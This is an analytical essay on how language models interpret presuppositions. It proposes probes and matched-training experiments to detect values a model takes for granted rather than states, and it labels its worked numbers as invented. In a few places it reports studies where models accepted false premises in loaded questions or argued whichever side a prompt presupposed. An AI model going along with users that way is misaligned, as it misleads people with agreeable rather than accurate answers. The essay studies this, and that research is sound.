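IMPPRES also provides some evidence about where the ability comes from. Three experts reviewed 200 inference examples of the kind used to fine-tune BERT, and at least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only eight. Jeretič and colleagues infer that BERT probably owed its success to pretraining. They suggest that people write expecting readers to draw such inferences, and that this expectation may leave patterns in the text that a model can learn. Of these tests, this one comes closest to examining how models learn from unstated content. But BERT seems to have learned a rule of English, that "Jo's cat" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and the result doesn't show whether a model also comes to believe what its training texts presuppose.

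### When a trigger pushes the answer

A trigger can also make a model wrongly answer "entailed". Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, started with inferences that people find trivial. For example, "Susan made a dress for Jill" leaves open whether Susan made a long dress, so the right answer is "neutral". They then put the same premise under a trigger, as in "They are aware that Susan made a dress for Jill". The trigger guarantees that Susan made the dress but adds nothing about its length, so the right answer is still "neutral". They used 23 triggers and four groups of pairs. Each cell below gives the percentage of "entailed" answers without a trigger and then with one.

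| Type of pair | Right answer | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" or "something" replaces a noun phrase | Entailed | 39 → 65 | 53 → 72 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| A valid change to more general or more specific wording | Entailed | 25 → 38 | 43 → 56 | 70 → 71 | 89 → 97 |
| An invalid change of the same sort | Neutral | 22 → 40 | 37 → 53 | 33 → 36 | 5 → 5 |
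| "Allegedly" or a similar adverb disappears | Neutral | 78 → 88 | 80 → 87 | 61 → 70 | 0 → 1 |

Triggers made GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT more likely to answer "entailed", which improved their results in the first two rows and worsened them in the last two. The improvement therefore doesn't show that triggers help them understand the sentence. GPT-4's answers changed less, and mostly with the adverbs. Llama 2 and a later version of ChatGPT didn't fit the pattern. Asking the earlier ChatGPT to reason step by step reversed the bias, so that it answered "entailed" less often under triggers, whether or not that answer was correct.

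Basmov and colleagues also tried verbs such as "hope" and "suspect", which do not imply that what follows them is true. GPT-3.5 and the earlier ChatGPT again answered "entailed" more often. GPT-4 shifted in the right direction, but it still answered "entailed" for 97% of the first group of pairs, while the human majority verdict was "neutral" for every pair in that group. In one such pair, the speaker hopes that the Danish crown princess has had a healthy son, and the hypothesis is that someone has had one.

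These models date from 2023 and today's are far more capable, so the error rates are out of date, but the design problem remains. A model that says the writer of the Maria sentence looks down on painting might wrongly say the same about the writer of "Her mother suspects that Maria is wasting her evenings on painting". A test that contains only sentences of the first kind would not reveal this error.

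### Theo's wife and the wetsuit

More recent work uses conditionals, which readers interpret differently from what linguistic theory predicts. Under Heim's rule, "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presupposes only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. Readers conclude that he has a wife whether or not he hates them. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem, and it also arises when a sentence presupposes a value judgment. Most people who read "If Maria moves to the coast, she will stop wasting her evenings on painting" would conclude that the writer thinks she is wasting them now, whether or not she moves.

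*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) varies 900 conditionals of this kind to make about 8,500 pairs. Versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa already trained on general inference examples gave the human answer to all 900 originals. But that answer was always "entailed", so a model that gave it every time would also have scored 100%. Variants that changed the trigger phrase so that the inference no longer held were a better test. In one, the premise became "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit", while the hypothesis was still that Matt has a wetsuit. The models, which now included small versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters each, correctly answered "neutral" for only 24% to 52% of such variants.

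Further training on presuppositions in conditionals did not fix this. On changed sentences with "again", all four models scored below 4%. Given that Nadia will never watch *Titanic* again, for example, they would infer that she has seen *Star Wars*. Results on possessives were mixed. On one group of items, Llama scored above 80% while DeBERTa got every item wrong. A single linguist reviewed the changed items, and some are debatable, such as whether "his garment" supports "wetsuit". But the inference from *Titanic* to *Star Wars* is clearly wrong, and a model that draws it is relying on the sentence's structure.

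A companion study, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared larger models with people. In it, 120 English speakers and four models rated from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was in each of 90 conditionals. The sentences differed in how strongly the "if" clause supported the presupposition. For example, being a scuba diver makes it much more likely that Jack has a wetsuit, but liking coffee doesn't make it more likely that Sara has one.

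The two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the sentences somewhat as people did, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. GPT-5's ratings showed no significant correlation with people's. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much better explanations, as judged by another model using a checklist of yes-or-no questions drawn from linguistic theory. Their explanations met just over 60% of the criteria, compared with about 40% for the smaller models. Azin and colleagues conclude that agreement with people may come from matching surface patterns, but they also acknowledge that the larger models may simply be better at putting reasons into words.

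Another possible reading is that the people were answering a different question. GPT-5 gave a 6 both to "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" and to "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". The researchers treat this as a failure to notice that coffee is irrelevant. But the instructions told everyone to assume an honest and reliable speaker, and such a speaker would be unlikely to mention "her wetsuit" unless Sara had one. The theory behind the study also predicts a stronger presupposition when the "if" clause is irrelevant, because a listener then has no reason to make it depend on the condition. GPT-5's average rating was higher for irrelevant clauses (6.5) than for relevant ones (5.8), while people rated the irrelevant ones lower. With irrelevant clauses, people seem to have judged by how common it is to own the thing in question. A low correlation with people on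 these items may mean that GPT-5 recovered the presupposition more literally than they did.

### Agreement with readers, and bias in it

A researcher who uses a model to look for hidden values will get a skewed picture if the model recovers presuppositions less accurately from some kinds of text than from others. Atwell, Simons and Alikhani (2025), in *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments*, looked for such differences in six open models. They mainly used 1,200 passages for which people had rated how certain the speaker was of an embedded claim, such as the claim after "know" or "think". The highest correlation between a model's judgments and people's was 0.79.

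Agreement was lower in all six models when the subject of the verb was female. The gap ranged from 0.05 for Mistral (0.59 against 0.64) to 0.27 for Mixtral (0.45 against 0.72). To check whether biased human raters caused the gap, the researchers took sentences whose subject was "someone", replaced that word with "a man" or "a woman", and gave them to GPT-3. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.14 for "a man" and 0.10 for "a woman", so most of the drop came from naming either gender. The human ratings were all for "someone", so the comparison assumes that people would have answered the same way about a man or a woman. The gap in the six models is better evidence, but its cause is unknown, and female subjects may have appeared in harder sentences.

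The political results are weaker. An automatic classifier of modest accuracy sorted newspaper passages by ideology, and models often agreed least with people on passages it labelled economically right-wing. Few of those results were statistically significant. There were so few of those passages that even one model's correlation of −1.00 was not significant.

### Judgements in political speeches

Nearly all of this concerns facts, such as whether somebody owns a cat. The IMPAQTS corpus of Italian political speeches comes much closer to values. Experts marked passages in which politicians conveyed contestable content without asserting it, and wrote out that content. One speaker says that Italy does not need another government led by Monti, and that the last thing it needs is "another government that is a slave to the banks". The experts wrote out the unstated claim that Monti's government is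 a slave to the banks.

Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle (2025), in *They want to pretend not to understand*, drew about 32,000 such passages from the corpus, slightly more than half of them presuppositions and the rest implicatures. When models had to pick the right explanation out of four, GPT-4o mini scored 70%, and three smaller models scored between 43% and 62%. Only GPT-4o mini beat the 64% that a simple rule would have scored by choosing the explanation that shared the most wording with the passage. No human took the test, but the researchers estimated a ceiling of 91% from the judgments of linguists who had seen the explanation and assessed how much of the speech one needed to understand it.

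GPT-4o mini then had to explain passages in its own words. Linguists rated 21% of its explanations fully correct, or 27% when the prompt defined presuppositions and implicatures and asked for step-by-step reasoning. About two-thirds of its explanations were at least partly correct. It did about equally well on presuppositions and implicatures.

The marking was strict, and only one linguist marked each answer. One passage implied that the Prime Minister was wrong to play down low turnout in Emilia-Romagna. The model answered that the passage implied the dismissal was superficial, and the linguist marked this totally wrong because superficial does not mean mistaken. A passage can also imply several things, but the corpus records only one. Paci and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and suggest that knowing who was speaking, and when, would have helped. Even so, a small model often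 recovered a politician's unstated judgement, and a current frontier model would presumably do so more often.

### Going along with the premise

Researchers usually test acceptance by planting a false presupposition and seeing whether the model objects. Sieker and colleagues did this with invented conference appearances by German politicians, using GPT-4o and small models from the Llama and Mistral families. All three struggled to reject the false content. How well they did depended on the wording that carried the presupposition, the political party and how probable the scenario was.

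A model that fails to object to a false presupposition may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have it and still not correct the error. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) separates these possibilities by asking about political facts in two ways. A direct question checks whether the model has the knowledge, and a loaded question presupposes something false about the same fact. For example, the direct question might be "Is Norway a member of the EU?" and the loaded one "Why did Norway join the EU?" The models had considerable trouble correcting the user's false belief when asked loaded questions. This suggests that a test of knowledge alone would overstate how well a model resists false premises.

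Researchers studying presupposed values have to look for a change in the model's position, because there is no false premise for the model to catch. *Framing the Narrative* (September 2026) found that assumptions embedded in a question shifted the stance of all seven models in its primary analysis. It also warns that engaging with a premise may not be the same as endorsing it. A model that answers "How can Maria stop wasting her evenings on painting?" with a timetable may have accepted that painting is a waste of her evenings, or it may have treated the question as a request for a timetable. A shift in stance also doesn't show what training instilled, since the same parameters produced both answers and only the wording of the question differed.

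The reasoning that many models now write before they answer may not show whether they noticed and accepted what a sentence takes for granted. In an August 2026 comparison of explicit and implicit cues to a preference, the reasoning text of all 15 models tested acknowledged the implicit cues less often than the explicit ones. The models may have missed the implicit cues, or they may have picked them up without mentioning them. A model could therefore plan Maria's week around the idea that painting is a waste of time without mentioning that idea in its reasoning, and researchers would have to infer it from the plan.

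## How to build a probe that separates stated from presupposed values

A model asked for its opinion of painting may not state every judgement it relies on. To detect an unstated judgement, a researcher needs sentences that convey it in different ways and a score for how the model treats each one. Linguists' tests for presupposition can supply the sentences. Researchers can then use them to examine a finished model, or to train copies of a model and compare what the copies have learned.

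### Turning the linguists' tests into items

The table shows four ways to bring up one judgement, that painting is a waste of Maria's evenings. It also shows the effect of negating each sentence and of adding "not that those evenings were ever a waste".

| How the judgement comes up | Sentence | Effect of negation | Effect of the added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Maria's evenings of painting are a waste" | The speaker now denies it | Contradiction |
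| Presupposition | "Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting" | It remains | Contradiction |
| Conversational implicature | "She paints", in answer to "Does Maria do anything useful in the evenings?" | It disappears | The speaker withdraws the hint |
| Mention | "The phrase to translate was 'wasting her evenings on painting'" | Nobody made the judgement | No conflict |

Negation separates presupposition from assertion, and the added words separate implicature from both. A researcher can turn the sentences into test items by showing each one to a model and asking whether the speaker regards painting as a waste of Maria's evenings. The right answer is yes for the first three sentences as written, but when they are negated, it is yes only for the one that presupposes the judgment. A model that responds only to the word "wasting" will also answer yes for the translation exercise.

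Negation does not suit every trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that negation is awkward with "too", because in "Maria isn't wasting her evenings, too" it is unclear whether "too" falls inside the negation, and it therefore recommends trying several of the four forms. Hofmann, de Marneffe and Tonhauser (2024), in *Projection variation*, measured how far the forms agree. They gave 2,682 people sentences such as "Did Cole discover that Julian dances salsa?" and asked whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa, from 0 for no to 1 for yes. Across 20 verbs, the average was 0.48 under both "perhaps" and negation, 0.52 in questions and 0.56 under "if". (The averages are low partly because 15 of the verbs, such as "say" and "think", are not thought to presuppose that the clause after them is true.) The pattern varied by verb. Ratings for "know" were highest in questions,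 while those for "reveal" were highest under "if". A probe that used only one form could therefore rank one trigger above another when a different form would have reversed the order.

Projection items also need controls like those in IMPPRES, because a model can get them right for the wrong reason. *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) pairs each item with a control. For example, "The doctor did not shed tears again" implies that the doctor had shed tears before, but not that the doctor shed tears again. A model that accepts hypotheses because they share many words with the premise will accept both, and one that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get other items in the set wrong. DeBERTa, the best model tested, did poorly on these controls. Another control is to remove the trigger, as in work by Kabbara and Cheung that *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus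 GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) describes. "Rose's drawing stunned the audience" presupposes that Rose has a drawing, but "Rose stunned the audience" does not, and BERT-type models often inferred the drawing anyway.

Cancellation is less reliable for values because a speaker can attribute a judgement to someone else. "Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting, as her mother would put it" can look like a cancelled presupposition, so each item should make clear whose judgement it expresses.

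### "Hey, wait a minute"

A different test relies on how a listener would object. Shanon (1976) studied such objections, and von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004) used them to diagnose presuppositions. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* gives the example of someone who says, "I'm picking my guru up at the airport." A listener can sensibly reply, "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru," but it would be silly to reply, "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport," because the speaker was telling them that. The sentence therefore presupposes that the speaker has a guru and asserts that the speaker is going to the airport.

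Yablo regards the test as at best a sufficient condition, so content that passes is presupposed, but some presuppositions may fail. Passing may not be sufficient either. Pearson (2010), in *A modification of the "Hey, Wait a Minute" test*, notes that "Mary, who is a linguist, will do fieldwork this summer" allows the reply "I didn't know Mary is a linguist", although some linguists deny that such asides are presuppositions. Content also passes if the speaker appears to assume it but the sentence does not require it. If someone says, "If Mary made a reservation, she will have dinner with her boyfriend tonight", a listener can object that they didn't know Mary has a boyfriend. The speaker can then admit to not knowing whether she has one and still stand by the conditional, because she only eats out when she is seeing someone. A speaker who said only "Mary will have dinner with her boyfriend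 tonight" could not do this. Pearson proposes adding a second step to the test, which checks whether the speaker can stand by the sentence after admitting to not knowing whether the content is true.

The wording of the objection needs to change for values. "Know" is a presupposition trigger, so a listener who says "I didn't know that painting was a waste of time" has, taken literally, accepted the judgement. Asking "Hold on, who says painting is a waste?" avoids this problem. A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to this question and to the flat denial "No, it isn't", first after an assertion of the judgement and then after "Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting". If the model distinguishes stated from presupposed judgements, the probability of the denial should fall more than that of the question between the first context and the second, because the sentence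 about Maria doesn't assert the judgement. The tests of false presuppositions by Sieker and colleagues are a looser version of this method, in which the researcher only records whether the model objects.

An objection shows that the model has detected the presupposed judgement, but a lack of objection is hard to interpret because assistants seldom interrupt their users. The model may have missed the judgement, agreed with it, or let it pass to be polite.

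### A direct score and a taken-for-granted score

These items test comprehension. To find out whether a model leans towards the judgement itself, a researcher needs a score for what it says when asked and another for what it takes for granted. The direct score can be

E = log P(agree) − log P(disagree)

where the probabilities are those of the model's answers to a prompt such as "Painting is a waste of time. Do you agree or disagree?" A positive E is a stated value. Some models tend to agree with anything, so the prompt should also run with the opposite statement, "Painting is time well spent". Half the difference between the two results is then a fairer E, and a model that agrees equally with both statements scores zero.

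The taken-for-granted score compares four sentences:

T = [log P(s+) − log P(s−)] − [log P(c+) − log P(c−)]

Here s+ presupposes the value and s− presupposes its opposite, while c+ and c− are controls that contain the same value words without the trigger. For Maria they could be:

- s+: Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting.
- s−: Maria has stopped enriching her evenings with painting.
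- c+: The phrase to translate was "wasting her evenings on painting".
- c−: The phrase to translate was "enriching her evenings with painting".

Both s sentences report that Maria's evenings of painting have ended, and they differ in what they take for granted about those evenings. This matters because a sentence's probability depends on everything it conveys. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as

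P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where the sum runs over the messages m that a writer might intend, and g is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if not. P(m) can easily dominate. GPT-2 finds "The moons emerge" less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon. For someone testing grammar, P(m) is a nuisance that closely matched pairs help to remove. For someone testing values it is the quantity of interest, but it covers the whole message, so s+ and s− have to match in every other respect. "Maria has stopped enjoying her evenings of painting" would be a poor s−, because she may still be painting every night.

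The controls remove much of the difference that has nothing to do with Maria. "Wasting" and "enriching" are not equally common, one takes "on" and the other "with", and they may split into different numbers of tokens. Because c+ and c− contain the same phrases, subtracting them reduces these effects. The subtraction can also make T an underestimate. If a model assigns "wasting her evenings on painting" a higher probability because its training texts looked down on painters, c+ will be more probable too, and T will subtract part of what it is supposed to measure. A different kind of control, "Maria wastes her evenings on painting", would assert the judgement without a trigger. T would then measure how much more probable the model makes presupposing the value than asserting it, which is a useful but different quantity.

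### The Maria example with invented numbers

Suppose a model is given the statement "Painting is a waste of time" and assigns a probability of 0.08 to "agree" and 0.90 to "disagree." Then E = ln(0.08/0.90) = −2.4. For "Painting is time well spent," suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.04, so E = 3.2. The balanced E is (−2.4 − 3.2)/2 = −2.8, which indicates firm disagreement with the view that painting is a waste of time.

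The next table gives made-up log-probabilities for the four sentences, and for the same sentences with "singing" in place of "painting".

| | Painting | Singing |
|---|---|---|
| log P(s+) | −31.0 | −32.4 |
| log P(s−) | −35.5 | −35.4 |
| Difference | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| log P(c+) | −44.0 | −45.0 |
| log P(c−) | −46.2 | −47.1 |
| Difference | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| T | 2.3 | 0.9 |

For painting, T is 2.3. Because e^2.3 is about 10, the odds in favour of the disparaging version are ten times higher when Maria's narrator takes it for granted than when a translation exercise quotes it. But the odds also rise for singing. People mostly report that someone has stopped doing something bad, so "stopped wasting" is a far more natural phrase than "stopped enriching", whatever the activity. The translation exercise can't correct for this because it doesn't contain the word "stopped". Subtracting the T for singing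 does correct for it and leaves 1.4 for painting, or odds about four times higher. Without a comparison activity, T would suggest that the model disparages nearly every pastime.

Other triggers help for the same reason. "Maria is still wasting her evenings on painting" and "Maria has gone back to wasting her evenings on painting" presuppose much the same judgement without depending on how "stop" is typically used. Replacing "Maria" with "Marco" would show whether the judgement concerns painting in general or women who paint. A single pair is weak evidence, so a usable T would be an average over many sentences.

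With T measured against comparison activities, the two scores can combine in four ways:

| | T clearly positive | T near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **E positive** | The model endorses the value and takes it for granted | The model endorses the value when asked, but its wording does not rely on it |
| **E negative** | The model rejects the value when asked, but its wording relies on it | No sign of the value by either measure |

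The invented model, with E at −2.8 and T at 1.4, is in the bottom left. Researchers who compare direct and indirect bias in tuned assistants look for this combination. A model in the top right could have memorised a slogan, or it could be agreeing with users despite the balancing of E. If T were clearly negative, the model would be taking for granted the opposite value, that painting enriches an evening.

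### What a positive T cannot show

A model can predict an author's values without sharing them, and T does not distinguish the two because it is calculated from sentence probabilities. If disapproving neighbours write about painters more often than painters write about themselves, a model that predicts text well will have a positive T whether or not it has any leaning of its own.

If T falls to zero when "From the diary of a contented painter" is placed before the sentence, the model was probably estimating who wrote it. With an assistant, the researcher can also compare T for a sentence in someone else's letter with T for the same sentence in the assistant's own reply. If T stays positive in the assistant's replies across many prompts, despite hints about the author, the result would nearly meet the working definition of a value as a consistent tendency of a model's output. It would still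 be evidence only about wording, not about what the model does in a task such as planning a week.

The method also works less well on sentences that a model would not normally write. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared sentence probabilities with direct questions on 282 pairs that differ only in stress, such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" in answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" All 17 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, gave the right sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Small models did much worse at direct comparison, where they had to say which sentence was better, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better at it than their probabilities did. Pasternak suggests that because models rarely put words in capitals or bold without being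 asked, both sentences are improbable and noise hides the difference between them. As this explanation predicts, replacing the capitals with random strings of punctuation lowered the scores from probabilities proportionally more than those from direct comparison.

An assistant tuned to be warm may rarely write that anyone is wasting their evenings, so T could have the same problem. T is probably more reliable in base models, where direct questions work badly. Pasternak compares sentence probabilities to production and direct questions to comprehension, and argues that neither is the single correct measure. The case for using both is stronger for values, because a model can recognise a judgement without sharing it.

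Pasternak also ran every pair without its context. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, which showed that the items were biased. The equivalent test for the Maria example would be to replace "painting" with "it". If the model prefers "Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on it" just as strongly, its preference does not depend on painting.

### Training matched copies of a model

A finished model's score doesn't show how the model acquired the value. To find out whether presupposition can teach a value, an experimenter has to control the training text. One way is to invent a pastime the model can't have read about, say "plimming", and write a few thousand short stories that mention it. Each story has five versions that differ in only one passage.

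| Version | The passage that varies |
|---|---|
| Asserted | Maria's evenings of plimming were a waste, and she has stopped. |
| Presupposed | Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on plimming. |
| Implicated | Had Maria ever done anything useful in the evenings? "Well," said her brother, "she used to plim." |
| Mentioned | Maria has stopped plimming in the evenings. Her homework was to translate the verb "to waste". |
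| Neutral | Maria has stopped plimming in the evenings. |

The experimenter trains one copy of the same model on each version, in the same order and for the same number of steps, and repeats the whole procedure with different random seeds, since two runs on identical text can also differ. Uptake is a copy's score minus the neutral copy's score:

uptake = score(copy) − score(neutral copy)

Subtracting the neutral copy's E from the presupposed copy's removes the effects of further training in general and of training on text about plimming. If E is −1.0 for the neutral copy and −0.4 for the presupposed copy (again, invented figures), the uptake is 0.6. The presupposed copy's score still indicates disagreement with the claim that plimming is a waste of time, but the presuppositions have moved it toward agreement.

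To match the presupposed version, the asserted version mentions that Maria has stopped and judges only her evenings. If it said "Plimming is a waste of time," which applies to everybody, a larger effect might come from that generality rather than from the assertion. People can check the match by rating how strongly each passage conveys that plimming is a waste. If they rate the brother's remark much lower than the others, it would be unsurprising if models absorbed less from it.

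The test material must also differ from the training material. A copy trained thousands of times on "stopped wasting her evenings on plimming" will assign that sentence a higher probability, and its T will rise, even if it has learned nothing beyond the phrase. The test sentences therefore need different triggers and different people, and some tests should contain no value words at all, such as a request to fit plimming, cooking and choir practice into a busy week. A change on a form the copy was not trained on is especially informative. If training on presuppositions raises only T and training on assertions raises only E, each copy may have learned just a way of talking. If the copy trained on presuppositions also begins to agree that plimming is a waste, and drops it first from the week's plan, it is much more accurate to say that the model learned the judgement.

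### Why negated presuppositions need negated assertions beside them

All the value-laden versions except the implicated one put some form of "waste" near "plimming", so word association alone could make a model write disparagingly about plimming. An experimenter can distinguish this from learning what the writers convey by negating both the sentences that state the value and those that presuppose it. "Maria hasn't stopped wasting her evenings on plimming" still conveys that plimming is a waste, while "Maria's evenings of plimming weren't a waste" conveys the opposite in nearly the same words.

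| Training passage | If the model learns word association | If the model learns what the writers convey |
|---|---|---|
| Plain presupposition | Rises | Rises |
| Negated presupposition | Rises | Rises |
| Plain assertion | Rises | Rises |
| Negated assertion | Rises | Falls |
| Mention | Rises | Stays the same |

The entries give the expected change in the model's tendency to treat plimming as a waste. The two explanations make the same predictions for presuppositions, plain or negated, so a rise after training a copy on negated presuppositions alone would do little to distinguish them. The evidence comes from comparing that result with the result for negated assertions, where the predictions differ.

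There is reason to take the first explanation seriously. In *Say What You Mean!* (2023), Chen, Shi and colleagues gave language models keywords such as "lion", "live" and "ocean" and asked for a true sentence containing them. The sentence had to be negative to be true, as in "lions don't live in the ocean". The models often failed to produce a valid sentence, as one might expect if the keywords make a positive sentence more likely. Current models would surely do better at writing such sentences, but that doesn't settle what a model absorbs from negative sentences in training.

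Uptake might not fall cleanly even in a model that processes negation perfectly. People tend to deny that something is a waste of time when somebody has suggested that it is, so "plimming isn't a waste" hints that others think it is. If uptake from negated assertions is as high as from the mentioned version, association is the likely cause, but if it is lower, the word "not" has had at least some effect.

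### Other things to hold constant

Word overlap between the stories and the test is the easiest to check, by counting shared runs of words and dropping the items with the most overlap. Giving each version the same number of value-laden passages shows how the effect of one presupposition compares with that of one assertion. In ordinary text, however, presuppositions of a common value are probably far more numerous than assertions of it, so predicting the effect of real corpora requires a second comparison at realistic rates.

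Emotional tone can also distort the results. Thousands of stories about wasted evenings may make a model describe everything more negatively, including plimming. Training an extra copy on equally gloomy stories about the weather would reveal this, as would testing every copy on pastimes that no story mentions.

The probe should control for author identity, because a model can learn that one narrator despises plimming without generalizing the attitude to others. The stories should come from many narrators, in the same mixture for each version, and the test should include writers who did not appear in training. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used controls for neutral text, overlap, emotional tone and who is speaking.

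Finally, people have to confirm that the sentences convey what the experimenter intended. Asami and Sugawara asked people about existing items with change-of-state verbs, the class that includes "stop", and got the expected answer only 66% of the time even for plain affirmative sentences. In one item, "Omar is hiding Ben" was supposed to presuppose that Ben had been out in the open. A language model would be a cheaper judge, but Atwell and colleagues found that models' judgements about presupposition differ from people's and may be biased by gender, which could distort a comparison between Maria and Marco. The judges should also not know which version a sentence belongs to.

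### Multiple choice or free text

E is a forced choice between two answers, which makes it easy to score but sensitive to how the researcher lays out the options. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this sensitivity. In one experiment, GPT-4 chose the same position in the list up to 92% of the time, and the researchers removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. Telling a model that the options are in random order does not help. Running every item in both orders and adding the log-probabilities, as Pasternak does, cancels a fixed preference for one position. Didenko and colleagues also found that changing the topic, role or language could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. An E of −2.8 therefore means little by itself, and researchers should compare models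 only on identical items.

Reading E from the first token of an answer has another problem. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), earlier studies found that the option with the highest first-token probability is often not the one the model goes on to write, and that the mismatch is worse in models that follow instructions poorly. A difference in E between a base model and the assistant made from it could then reflect only how well each follows the format. A common remedy for base models is to score the full text of each option, such as "painting is a waste of time", by its log-probability divided by its length.

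For simple preferences, a forced choice partly predicts what a model writes freely. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a flower and so on, sometimes in one word and sometimes without a limit. Oak led 94% of the time with the limit and 95% without it. But the rankings of models by how unusual their answers were had a correlation of 0.58 between the two formats, and the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh. For values, there can be almost no agreement. Didenko and colleagues cite a study called STONIC in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median correlation of only 0.04 with the values in their free-text responses to situations. That figure rests on 14 cases, but it is a reason not to use E as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

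Free text can also test whether a model goes along with a presupposed value. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other asks why it believes they are necessary and even beneficial. Each prompt presupposes that the model holds the view. Another model then rates how far the two answers agree, from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100. GPT-4o scored 25 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, so GPT-4o largely argued whichever side the prompt presupposed. Refusing both prompts earns full marks, which favors cautious models, although Sonnet 4 did so for only 2% of pairs. The rating model was also imperfect, giving 82 to constructed pairs of consistent answers that people scored at 99.

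The score measures a model's consistency, not which side it favours. For presupposed values, it would be more useful to measure how the model's responses differ within each pair. For example, a model might readily explain why painting is a waste of time, but question the premise when the prompt presupposes that painting is worthwhile. That difference shows a leaning that the model's overall consistency would not show.

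The most natural approach is to have a model write text and count the presuppositions in it. Garassino and colleagues did this with political speeches. They took two speeches each by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein, and had ChatGPT-4 write a counterpart to each speech in February 2024. The prompt included the politician's name and party, the occasion, the topic and the first lines of the real speech. Two of the researchers marked every presupposition with questionable or loaded content and discarded the cases they could not agree on, which left 278.

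ChatGPT's speeches contained more loaded presuppositions per thousand words than the politicians' speeches did. Definite descriptions and change-of-state verbs produced more than 80% of ChatGPT's presuppositions and about 65% of the politicians'. The politicians favoured definite descriptions, often to attack someone, as when Schlein spoke of "your inhuman decree". ChatGPT favoured change-of-state verbs and mostly used them to take a position. In the two speeches it wrote as Schlein, six common verbs such as "defend" and "build" carried loaded presuppositions 17 times, compared with twice in the longer extracts from her real speeches. Many were stock phrases with the adjective changed. For example, ChatGPT wrote of building a Europe that listens to its peoples when imitating Le Pen, and a fairer and more humane Europe when imitating Schlein.

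The sample is small, and although the researchers usually agreed on the trigger, they agreed much less on what some presuppositions were for. The higher count is also weak evidence that ChatGPT relied on more values than the politicians did, because ChatGPT repeated a few formulas and the count included every repetition. Counting distinct judgements would better show how much a text takes for granted.

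The speeches also do not show whose values these were. The prompt assigned ChatGPT the role of a particular politician, so a speech that presupposes Europe ignores its peoples may reflect only what the model learned about Le Pen. Garassino and colleagues suggest that tuning against hostile language may explain why ChatGPT criticised less, but they could not check this without access to its training. To look for the model's own leaning, a researcher would give it no character to play and ask for the same kind of text about painting and about other pastimes. People who do not know the study's purpose would then mark which judgements each text relies on.

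## Training experiments in which the belief is never stated

Nobody appears to have published the plimming experiment, or any other that trains one copy of a model on text asserting a value and a matched copy on text presupposing the same value. But researchers have trained models on text that conveys a fact or a belief without stating it, then tested whether the models picked it up. The earlier experiments used facts, which have the advantage that everyone agrees on the right answer.

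### Hidden facts

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained copies of GPT-3.5 to predict each one's distance and direction from cities with ordinary names. No single distance identifies a city, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 km so that the models could not guess from a close neighbour. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

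A value is more like a biased coin than a city, because it shows up only as a difference in how often people write certain things. In the coin task, each training example was a single flip, and the models had to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. One flip of the first coin gives on average 0.026 nats of evidence against the second. That is about three times the evidence one document gave about its author's view of painting in the earlier invented example, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell the coins apart with 90% confidence. The models were not accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was consistent enough for the researchers to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, and all eight GPT-4 models, by the coin they had seen. Training can evidently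 combine many pieces of evidence that are each very weak. Models given up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, with no training on them, failed at both the city and coin tasks.

These tasks were easier than learning a value from ordinary text, because the training data contained little besides the relevant evidence and each city or coin had a name that the model could associate with what it learned. In an ordinary corpus, the sentences that presuppose painting is inferior have no such label. When Treutlein and colleagues mixed two arithmetic functions without naming them, the models did better than chance but still performed poorly.

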